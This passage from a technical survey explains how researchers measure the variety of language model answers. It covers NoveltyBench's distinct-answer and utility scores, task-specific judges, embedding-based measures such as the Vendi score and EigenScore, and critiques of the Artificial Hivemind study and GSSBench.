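Self-BLEU measures repetition instead. It scores each answer against the others using BLEU and averages the results, so a high value means little variety. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the share of a text's word sequences that also occur in a reference text, with a penalty for texts that are too short. For A and B, four of five words and three of four two-word sequences match, which gives √(0.8 × 0.75) = 0.77. The usual version also counts sequences of three and four words, and gives 0.67. For A and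 C, self-BLEU is zero. By both measures, a paraphrase therefore counts as more diverse than a different gift.

Distinct-n also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words recur. Guo and colleagues deal with this by sampling the same number of word sequences, 40,000, for every comparison. They use it only to measure variety of vocabulary, and they measure variety of grammar and of meaning separately.

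### Grouping by meaning

One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Under two-way entailment, two answers belong to the same class only if each entails the other. A language-inference model checks both directions. Requiring both keeps vague answers separate from specific ones, such as "She would like a plant" and "She would like an orchid", where the second entails the first but the first does not entail the second.

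The same strictness can separate "Paris" from "Paris, on the Seine", which most users would consider the same answer. Two-way entailment works best on short factual answers, where researchers use it to calculate semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It works poorly on fiction: Marta's first story and Jonas's have the same plot, but they don't entail each other because the names and details differ.

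Another approach is to train a classifier on pairs of answers that people have labeled as the same or different. Zhang and colleagues did this for NoveltyBench, using a standard they call functional equivalence. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They count two stories with the same plot but different character names as equivalent, so the three lighthouse stories would form two classes.

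A general-purpose language model can judge whether two answers differ without any extra training. The researcher gives it the prompt, both answers and a written definition of "different". The definition can be adjusted for each task, but switching to another judge model can change the verdict.

### From pairs to classes

These methods compare two answers at a time, but counting distinct answers requires grouping them into classes. NoveltyBench does this greedily, starting the first class with the first answer. The software compares each later answer with one randomly chosen member of each existing class, adds it to the first class that matches, and starts a new class if none does.

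This works perfectly if A matching B and B matching C implies that A matches C, but judgments about whether two answers mean the same thing often don't follow that rule. Suppose the gift suggestions are flowers (A), a flower-arranging class (B) and a pottery class (C). A classifier might match A with B because both involve flowers, and B with C because both are classes, but not A with C.

The number of classes then depends on the order in which the answers arrive. If A and C come first, they start separate classes and B joins one of them, which makes two. If B comes first and A joins it, the software picks one of the two at random to compare with C, and finds one class if it picks B and two if it picks A. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that compares each new answer with every answer kept so far and discards it if any of them matches. That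 removes the random choice, but the three gifts still make one class if B comes first and two otherwise.

Other procedures don't depend on order, but they have drawbacks. Merging all answers connected by a chain of matches always puts A, B and C in one class, but a long chain can join answers that have nothing in common. Requiring every pair within a class to match gives at least two classes, but doesn't settle whether B belongs with A or C. Ten answers make only 45 pairs, so a researcher can check them all to see how often such conflicts occur, or shuffle the answers several times and average the counts.

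### NoveltyBench

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them and took the other 1,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They removed inappropriate requests and repeated users, then had GPT-4o select prompts that allow varied answers. GPT-4o's selections agreed with human labels on 85% of a sample of 100. Liu and colleagues later dropped eight of the 100 handwritten prompts, four because they ask for several answers at once and four because they don't have more than one correct answer.

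Drawing ten answers per prompt is meant to detect when a model keeps giving the same answer, as GPT-4o does in an example from Zhang and colleagues. Asked five times for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. Eight of the researchers answered the same question, and each named a different car.

The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers, trained the classifier on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100. It agreed with the human label on 79% of the test pairs, but with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 86%. An appendix gives the accuracy as 71%, though it reports the same F1 score, 0.811, as the passage that gives 79%. F1 combines the rates of false and missed matches, and on 100 pairs a score of 0.811 fits 79 correct verdicts, not 71.

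A 21% error rate matters more when counting classes than when judging a single pair. If the classifier made errors at random at that rate, it would sort ten rewordings of one answer into about two classes on average, and ten entirely different answers into only about five. Some models score well above five, so the real errors probably occur mostly on borderline pairs. These errors would still tend to pull very low and very high counts toward the middle.

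Liu and colleagues retested the classifier on 100 new pairs from another collection. It was right 88% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.735. These scores imply that only about a quarter of the pairs matched, so always answering "different" would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

#### Distinct answers and utility

The benchmark's first score, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k answers. Its second, utility_k, also takes account of quality and of the user's limited patience. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. A user with that level of patience and no upper limit would look at five answers on average. An answer that repeats an earlier class is worth nothing:

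utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer is the first in its class and 0 otherwise. The fraction at the front makes the weights add up to 1. The quality score comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer.

Suppose three answers have qualities of 8, 8 and 6, and the second repeats the first. The weights before scaling are 1, 0.8 and 0.64, and the fraction is 0.2 / 0.488 = 0.41, so the utility is

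0.41 × (8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6) = 4.85

If the second answer had been new, the utility would have been 7.48. If the same three answers had come with the repeat last instead of second, the utility would have been 5.25. The order of independent samples is random, so its effect averages out over many prompts but adds noise to the utility for any single prompt.

These are some of the scores from the conference version of the paper:

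| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The public leaderboard for NoveltyBench and another version of the paper list each of these distinct scores as exactly 1 higher, so GPT-4o has 3.88. The lower scores are probably right. The UK government's library of AI evaluations includes its own version of NoveltyBench, and a December 2025 run on GPT-4o mini gave 2.62 distinct answers, compared with 2.65 in the lower set and 3.65 in the higher one. The run's utility score was 3.55 rather than the published 3.11, which the library's documentation attributes to a different reward model.

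#### Why distinctness alone misleads

Llama 3.2 1B gives more than twice as many distinct answers as GPT-4o but has lower utility. Its utility of 2.81 is what a model would get for ten different answers each worth 2.81 out of 10. Bad answers often differ from one another because there are many ways to misunderstand a question. A model that repeated one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores barely above that.

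The two scores can also rank methods differently for the same model. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) tests a prompt that has the model write a random string and use it to choose its answer, for example by adding up the character codes. With DeepSeek-R1 and eight answers per handwritten prompt, this method gave 6.19 distinct answers and a utility of 5.92. Raising the temperature to 1 instead gave fewer distinct answers, 5.57, but a slightly higher utility, 6.03. On prompts that ask for names, both methods gave 7.57 distinct answers, but utility was 6.62 with the random string and 7.75 with the raised temperature.

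Utility also depends on a choice about how much a later answer is worth. Liu and colleagues removed this patience factor. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total possible for the full number of answers, including repeats. The example with qualities of 8, 8 and 6 scores 14/30, or 47%, in any order.

One study compared 18 open-weight models, using 50 answers per prompt. On the WildChat prompts, the best model overall had only 1 billion parameters and gave about 43 distinct answers with an average quality of 3.0. Choosing the best model separately for each prompt would have given about 39 distinct answers with an average quality of 4.5 and raised coverage from 23.8% to 33.0%. A measure that counts the fiftieth answer as much as the first favors models that keep producing new answers, even mediocre ones. Such a measure is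 suitable when a user wants a long list, but not when they will read only three suggestions.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out that a different way of carrying out a task may pass every automatic check and still be risky or expensive. It recommends reporting correctness, invalid answers and practical costs alongside any count of distinct solutions.

#### Scores since 2025

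The leaderboard's entries all date from March 2025, and none of its models is still among the leading ones. Later papers have mostly tested small or older models. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.09 distinct answers for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 7.35 for a version of Llama 3.1 trained to give varied answers. The paper's method, which has the model connect the user's question to material from web searches for random nouns, raised these figures to 4.48 and 7.67.

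Published scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. A table of benchmark results in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) has no NoveltyBench entry for GPT-5.4 or its two smaller versions. Liu and colleagues tested frontier versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini with their own measure and found that none was best in every case. The low scores in the table above are therefore good evidence about the models of 2024 and early 2025, but they don't show how varied the answers of today's models are.

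### A different rule for each task

NoveltyBench applies one classifier to dice rolls, poems and car recommendations. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that no single rule can work for all of these, because what makes two answers meaningfully different depends on what the user asked for. They divide tasks into eight categories:

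| Task | Example | What counts as a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing; answers should agree |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Rolling a six-sided die | Another outcome |
| Problem with one solution | Counting the divisors of 196 | Another method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another approach |
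| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or tone |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | Another view |

A classifier that compares only final answers would give the wrong result for the mathematics row. It would treat an algebraic and a geometric solution as the same when they reach the same number, even though the difference in method is useful. It would also count two solutions that reach different numbers as useful variety, even though at least one of them contains a mistake.

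Jain and colleagues also used the categories to generate answers. They had the model identify a prompt's category, then added an instruction to vary the relevant feature, such as the problem-solving method. They tested this on 344 prompts with five models, drew five answers to each prompt, and used three models as judges to count the distinct answers.

On questions with one correct answer, high temperatures and general requests for "different" responses produced about two answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the category-specific instruction, the three commercial models gave only one. On mathematics problems, general requests did not produce different methods, while the category-specific instruction produced two or three. The instruction made no significant difference for random choices or questions with many correct answers, presumably because the meaning of "different" is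 already clear in those cases.

The choice of rule also changed how much quality appeared to drop. When the researchers measured GPT-4o's variety by vocabulary and its quality with a general reward model, more varied answers looked much worse. When they used the task-specific judges and a grading checklist for each prompt, the loss was negligible. Some of this improvement is built in, because the instructions ask for variation in exactly the features the judges count. The method also depends on the model recognizing the type of task. The three commercial models chose the right category 82% to 86% of the time, but the two small open-weight models did so only 56% and 46% of the time, and their loss of quality was more noticeable.

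### Checking the rule against people

One could object that using a classifier or a model judge replaces one arbitrary rule with another. Distinct-n has a fixed definition, but a classifier's results depend on who labeled its training pairs and on the cutoff for calling two answers different. The UK library makes this cutoff adjustable, with a default of 0.102. A model judge's results depend on how its instructions are worded.

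The best reply is that people largely agree about which answers differ, even when nobody gives them a detailed rule, so rules can be tested. Jain and colleagues recruited 22 people and had each of them label 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o. Half saw only a general instruction to mark answers that a user would find meaningfully different, and half saw the definition for the relevant category. The majority verdicts of the two groups had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The researchers then compared several automatic measures with the verdicts of the group that had only the general instruction:

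| Measure | All pairs | Many correct answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| File compression | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Distance between embeddings | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Task-specific judges (three models) | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.87 |

These results support the reply, but they count against the NoveltyBench classifier. It did slightly worse overall than comparing vocabulary, and its correlation with human judgments was close to zero on questions such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", where the right verdict is usually obvious. A classifier trained on human labels may not match other people's judgments on other pairs. Zhang and colleagues' paper lists one researcher as responsible for annotating the pairs, so the 79% accuracy may measure agreement with one person's judgment.

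The evidence for the task-specific judges is encouraging but thin. Each category had only 15 pairs, and a judge that gets all 15 right could still have a true error rate of up to about 18%. Two of the three methods that produced the pairs also used the category-specific instructions, so the answers often differed in the way the judges had been told to look for. Jain and colleagues left out mathematics because their annotators lacked the training to judge it, even though the categories seem most useful there.

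People also agree less about some tasks than others. Annotators gave matching labels 99% of the time on questions with one correct answer but only 74% of the time on creative writing. The figure across all tasks was 90%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. For stories, some of the disagreement between a judge and the majority therefore reflects disagreement among readers, which a single count of "different" stories doesn't show.

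Replacing the judge is another way to test a rule. *Functional Entropy* (2026) does this for code. A model judges whether two programs do the same thing, and the paper uses the amount of agreement among samples to predict whether a program is correct. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made little difference. GPT-4o mini was a noticeably worse judge, but in most cases agreement based on its verdicts still predicted correctness about as well as the strongest alternatives, or better.

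## Measuring spread with embeddings

Sorting answers into classes requires deciding whether each pair is the same or different, even when two stories share half a plot. With embeddings, researchers can instead measure how similar two answers are. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Its developers train it on pairs of texts so that related texts get more similar vectors than unrelated texts do. The individual numbers have no clear meaning, so researchers compare whole vectors.

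The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

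### Three scores for a set of answers

The simplest score is the mean pairwise distance:

mean pairwise distance = 1 − (sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Suppose a model gives three answers, two of them identical and the third unrelated. The three pairwise similarities are 1, 0 and 0, so the mean distance is 2/3.

The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of answers. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, arrange the similarities of n answers in an n-by-n matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. They then compute the eigenvalues of the result, which measure how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. These eigenvalues are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

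Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of K/n

For the three answers, K/n is

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Answer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

With two identical answers and one unrelated answer, the eigenvalues are 2/3 for the identical pair, 1/3 for the unrelated answer, and 0. The entropy is 0.637 nats, which gives a Vendi score of about 1.89. Three identical answers would score 1, and three unrelated answers would score 3. Whenever answers fall into groups that are identical within each group and unrelated across groups, the Vendi score equals the effective number computed from the groups' shares.

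EigenScore also uses eigenvalues, but it averages their logarithms. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, designed it to detect wrong answers, on the theory that a model's answers vary more when it doesn't know. The formula is

EigenScore = (1/n) ln det(Σ + αI) = (1/n) × (sum of ln λ over all n eigenvalues)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the n embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant (0.001 in the paper) that the formula adds to every eigenvalue of Σ. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so without α a single duplicate would make the determinant zero and send its logarithm to minus infinity.

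If the three example vectors have length 1 and their entries average zero, the eigenvalues of Σ are 2, 1 and 0, and the EigenScore is −2.07. Three identical answers score −4.24 and three unrelated ones score 0.00. The scale depends heavily on α. Setting α to one millionth would change the example's score from −2.07 to −4.37.

Researchers also compute Σ in different ways. Chen and colleagues took each embedding from a middle layer of the language model itself, at the last token, and centered it by subtracting the average of its entries. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting wrong answers, uses the last layer, averages over all the generated tokens, and computes the covariance across answers. EigenScores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

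Chen and colleagues justify the formula by noting that the entropy of a multivariate normal distribution is half the log determinant of its covariance matrix, plus a constant. The formula is only loosely related to entropy here, because ten answers are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution in thousands of dimensions well.

### Equal distances, different clusters

A mean doesn't show how the answers are arranged. Suppose three models each write ten metaphors about time. In the first two rows below, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they use the same metaphor and 0 otherwise.

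| Ten metaphors | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rivers and four weavers | 0.53 | 1.96 | −5.21 |
| Seven rivers, a thief, a candle and a train | 0.53 | 2.56 | −3.95 |
| Ten answers, every pair with a similarity of 0.47 | 0.53 | 5.74 | −0.40 |

The first two sets have the same mean distance because 21 of the 45 pairs match in each. The 0.47 in the last row is 21/45. A user who kept asking would get two metaphors from the first model and four from the second, and the Vendi score reflects that difference.

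Mean distance also becomes less informative as variety grows. In a large sample with m unrelated groups of equal size, it is about 1 − 1/m. Going from 2 groups to 4 raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975, while the Vendi score doubles in both cases.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores with an adjustable order, where higher orders give more weight to common answers. The version above has order 1. At order 2, the score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This is 1.92 for both of the first two sets, so the difference between them disappears again.

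### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known study of repetition in language models, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), measures the mean pairwise similarity between answers, using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, chose 100, and drew 50 answers to each from every model at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail in the main analysis.

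Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and the average similarity of those pairs was above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues call this combination of repetition within models and similarity between them an "Artificial Hivemind".

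A further test used min-p sampling, with a cutoff of 0.1 and a temperature of 2, to try to increase variety. Fewer similarities were above 0.9, but 81% were still above 0.7 and 61.2% above 0.8. The paper's text describes these percentages as shares of response pairs, but the chart they come from appears to show an average for each request. The test also changed the temperature and the truncation method together, so it does not isolate the effect of min-p. The main results are limited too, because sampling with a top-p of 0.9 narrows the range of answers before their similarity is measured.

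#### What to compare 0.8 with

For reference, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from the whole pool and found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. These random pairs nearly always answer different requests, so they differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in ideas. Even a very inventive model's answers to one request would be much more similar, because they share a subject. Comparing 0.8 with the random pairs therefore exaggerates how similar the ideas are. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the current version of the paper, where they say that the random pairs indicate the scale of similarity but are "not a matched baseline".

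Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the original data. Jiang and colleagues had given them answers from 43 of the models. Schaeffer's team selected pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Claude Fable 5 labeled the idea in each answer for 15 requests, and a clustering algorithm separated the answers by their embeddings for 50 requests.

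| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labeled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters of embeddings | 0.72 | 32% |

Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same request. The lowest cross-model average in the original study, 0.71, is about the score that two answers with different ideas would get.

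Some of the effect remains when Schaeffer and colleagues compare their 20% and 32% with the 61.2% reported under min-p. They conclude that similarities above 0.8 are two to three times as common as different ideas alone would produce. If the 61.2% refers to averages for whole requests, that ratio compares two different quantities and is only a rough guide. The pairs with different ideas also came from models, so the baseline already includes any writing style that the models share.

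The same baseline affects the Vendi score. Ten answers with ten different ideas score only 3.2 if each pair has a similarity of 0.7, while ten close paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 score 1.6. So with ordinary text embeddings, a Vendi score of 3 for ten answers doesn't mean that the answers contain three ideas, although the score's definition suggests that it does.

#### Rivers and weavers

In one example, Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time. They projected the embeddings of 1,250 answers onto two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

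Schaeffer and colleagues found that such a projection preserved only 18% to 19% of the variation in the answers they received from the original team. They had Claude Fable 5 read 2,150 of those answers and record what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of them, thieves in 4.5%, and weaving in only 3.3%. Most other comparisons were rare. The description of two clusters is therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the models look more repetitive.

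The researchers also collected 750 new answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Time was an unusually favorable example for the hivemind claim, because it had the highest average similarity within models of the twelve topics the researchers had chosen in advance. Across all twelve topics, that average was 0.805, close to the original result, so the measured repetition persisted in models from 2025 and early 2026.

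#### What human answers would add

Neither study has a human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it nearly as often as models do. If 50 people each wrote one metaphor and 40 chose a river, a model that chose it 80% of the time would match them. If only five people chose it, the same model would be far narrower than the public. The model's similarity score would be the same in both cases.

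A good baseline would use the same requests and the same number of answers, each from a different person. It would also have to exclude answers copied from a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers on three requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that models had written most of them.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) shows how a comparison with human text can change the impression that a similarity score gives. It covers 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 when AI had written them entirely and 0.467 otherwise. The difference is small, though statistically clear because there are so many pairs. If both sets of similarities follow bell curves of equal width, a random pair of AI reviews is more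 alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time. The other reviews include some that people wrote with AI help, so the gap between AI and unaided human writing may be larger. The comparison also does not measure how varied several AI reviews of the same paper would be.

#### Similarity between models

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests, using 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style. For each measure they computed

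N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

N is 1 if answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs. Embeddings gave the highest value of all 25 measures, 0.905. BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, gave 0.341, and comparing the models' opening phrases gave 0.115. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models' answers are similar in meaning but differ in wording.

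However, part of the 0.905 comes from the same unmatched baseline. The embedding distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, which mostly answered different requests. If the random distance were 0.3, roughly what different ideas might give on the same request, N would fall to 0.62. Answers from two models were still about 74% farther apart than answers from one model, so using several models adds some variety.

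In a comparison of releases from 2024 to 2026, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly, although their embeddings grew closer.

### Testing the scores on sets of known diversity

Researchers can test a diversity score on answers whose diversity they already know. Varying the sampling temperature is one way to produce such answers, but it mostly changes their wording. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, found that measures based on word sequences tracked temperature well but detected differences in meaning poorly.

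Tevet and Berant paid workers to write sets of five responses to prompts such as the opening of a story or a Reddit comment. Each set was meant to have either high or low diversity of content, and the instructions encouraged varied wording in both cases. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a high-diversity set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while a low-diversity set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

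A good score should separate the two kinds of set. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports the accuracy of several measures on these data, using the best possible cutoff for each. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Measure | Short prompts | Replies to comments | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings, all sets | 90% | 83% | 87% |
| Distinct-n, all sets | 75% | 74% | 74% |
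| Sentence embeddings, wording variety equalized | 85% | 76% | 80% |
| Distinct-n, wording variety equalized | 51% | 51% | 51% |

The embedding score Tevet and Berant tested is the mean distance between pairs of outputs, embedded with Sentence-BERT, a 2019 model. It works well even when counting words is useless, which is strong evidence that embeddings capture meaning. Its accuracy drops by 5 to 7 percentage points when the sets have equally varied wording, so it relied partly on differences in wording. Tevet and Berant also found that people judged diversity of content substantially better than any automatic measure.

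Khoriaty and colleagues used these data to test a score based on token probabilities and noticed a problem in how the workers had produced them. Each worker wrote five different continuations for the high-diversity set, then picked one and paraphrased it five times for the low-diversity set. Workers tended to pick specific, dramatic endings, so the text in the low-diversity sets is less predictable as well as less varied.

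This confound is most serious for scores that treat surprising text as a sign of diversity, because it raises the scores of low-diversity sets. Its effect on embeddings is less clear. Five paraphrases of a dramatic ending with a shark in it may share more distinctive content than five paraphrases of a bland one, which would make low- and high-diversity sets easier to separate. Nobody appears to have measured this. A new collection could remove the confound by choosing at random which continuation to paraphrase.

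The task is also easier than most real uses. Five paraphrases of one sentence and five deliberately different sentences are near the two ends of the scale, and models' answers often fall in between. Qiu and colleagues tested that middle range by having people rate 90 pairs of model answers to open-ended requests. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.42 with the ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.61. With 90 pairs, some of the difference may be chance, and the researchers had edited some pairs to vary their form. Still, 0.42 is well below the 0.78 that Jain and colleagues found for embeddings on a mix of tasks that included questions with obvious verdicts.

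#### Which formula works best

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, held the embeddings fixed and compared 21 formulas for measuring diversity. They varied one property of a dataset at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how far apart the topics were. Each test used five datasets of 10,000 items each, ranked in a known order of diversity, and a formula did well if its scores reproduced that order. The tests used artificial vectors and sentences from Wikipedia.

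Mean pairwise distance worked fairly well on the artificial vectors, but its average correlation with the correct order fell by about half on Wikipedia. The Vendi score averaged 0.77 on Wikipedia, and the best formula, Graph Entropy, averaged 0.88. Graph Entropy links the vectors into a network and computes an entropy from that network. The log determinant, which EigenScore is based on, ranked the artificial datasets perfectly by the distance between topics, but its correlation on the Wikipedia version of that test was 0.24.

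Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. Their evidence is strong for large collections of text but weaker for ten answers to one prompt, where the texts are far fewer and share a topic.

### GSSBench

Another way to test a score is to compare prompts that should differ in breadth. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation space size*, built GSSBench from 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one allows more answers than the other. "Name a land animal" is broader than "What is the fastest land animal?", and a request for any email is broader than a request for an email to a particular person. The researchers drew ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1 and top-k 10. A score's accuracy was the fraction of pairs in which it was higher for the broader prompt, so guessing would give 0.50.

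| Score | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore, separate embedding model | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| EigenScore, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| EigenScore, original version | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Overlap in wording | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

One of the two modified versions of EigenScore came first for every model. The original version was barely better than guessing, and for two models it was slightly worse. Yu and colleagues say the original uses the last layer, but Chen and colleagues used a middle layer, so this may not be a fair test of the published method. Either way, the choice of embedding mattered more than the log determinant, which all three versions share.

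These accuracies are hard to interpret because they depend on both the score and the model. Yu and colleagues assume that a model's actual breadth roughly follows the correct order, but their paper gives reason to doubt this, since it is about models that give too few answers to creative prompts and too many to factual ones. Suppose a model always names a lion when asked for a land animal and a cheetah when asked for the fastest land animal. Its breadth is one answer for both prompts, so an accurate score would be equal for both, which would count as an error on the benchmark.

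A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let a be the chance that the model's breadth follows the correct order, and b the chance that the score ranks the model's breadth correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent and there are no ties, the score earns a point when both are right or both are wrong:

accuracy = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The accuracy is 0.68 both when a = 0.95 and b = 0.70 and when a = 0.70 and b = 0.95, so a well-behaved model with a mediocre score can get the same result as a badly behaved model with an excellent score.

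Comparisons between scores on the same model are safer, because the model's errors are the same for every score. Even then, high accuracy might not show that a score measures spread. A program that ignored the answers and guessed from the prompts which should produce broader answers could approach 100% accuracy, even for a model that always repeated itself. Comparisons between models are weaker still. Qwen3 0.6B had higher accuracy than Qwen3 8B with seven of the paper's eight scores, which could mean that its breadth is better calibrated or easier to measure.

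Researchers could separate the two errors directly for some of the prompts, such as the group that asks the model to choose from a list of colors. They could take a few hundred draws to measure how widely the model spreads its choices, then compare the scores from ten draws with that measurement.

Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that depends less on the assumption. For all five models, both modified EigenScores were significantly higher when the model asked for clarification in at least one of its ten answers to an ambiguous prompt. Part of this difference may be automatic, since a clarifying question differs from an ordinary answer and so adds to the spread.

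### Sensitivity to the embedding model, length, topic and style

A similarity threshold such as 0.8 means different things with different embedding models. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched from text-embedding-3-small to Google's EmbeddingGemma, the average similarity between answers from the same language model rose from 0.805 to 0.831, although the answers hadn't changed. The choice of embedding model can also change which formula looks best. In Su and colleagues' Wikipedia tests, mean pairwise distance was poor at detecting both the number of topics and their evenness when used with the small MiniLM model. It was reasonable at both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With a third model, similar in size to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it was good at detecting evenness but poor at detecting the number of topics. Repeating an analysis with a second embedding model takes little extra work because it needs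 no new answers.

The topic has a much larger effect, as shown by the jump from 0.11 to 0.70 for different ideas on the same request. Two models' scores are comparable only if both answered the same prompts. Averages over prompts can also hide large differences, since some prompts, like the one about time, leave less room for variety than others.

Answer length seems to have little effect on measured spread. Across 500 pairs of answers, Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between similarity in length and similarity of embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, and the median answer length ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the original. The rewording that increased spread the most produced the shortest answers. Long answers are still hard to compare, because one vector has to represent everything in them. Qiu and colleagues show two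 answers with an embedding similarity of 0.85 that differ in length, structure and some of their content. People rated their overall similarity only 2 out of 5.

Embeddings largely miss layout, which is an advantage for someone counting ideas. The use of lists had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings of similarity in form, but only 0.14 with embedding similarity. But unusual wording can raise a score without adding ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of the pooled answers, a close relative of the Vendi score, rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, as labeled by Claude Fable 5, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The labels may have missed some new ideas, because the share of answers that Claude Fable 5 could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%.

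## Measuring spread from token probabilities

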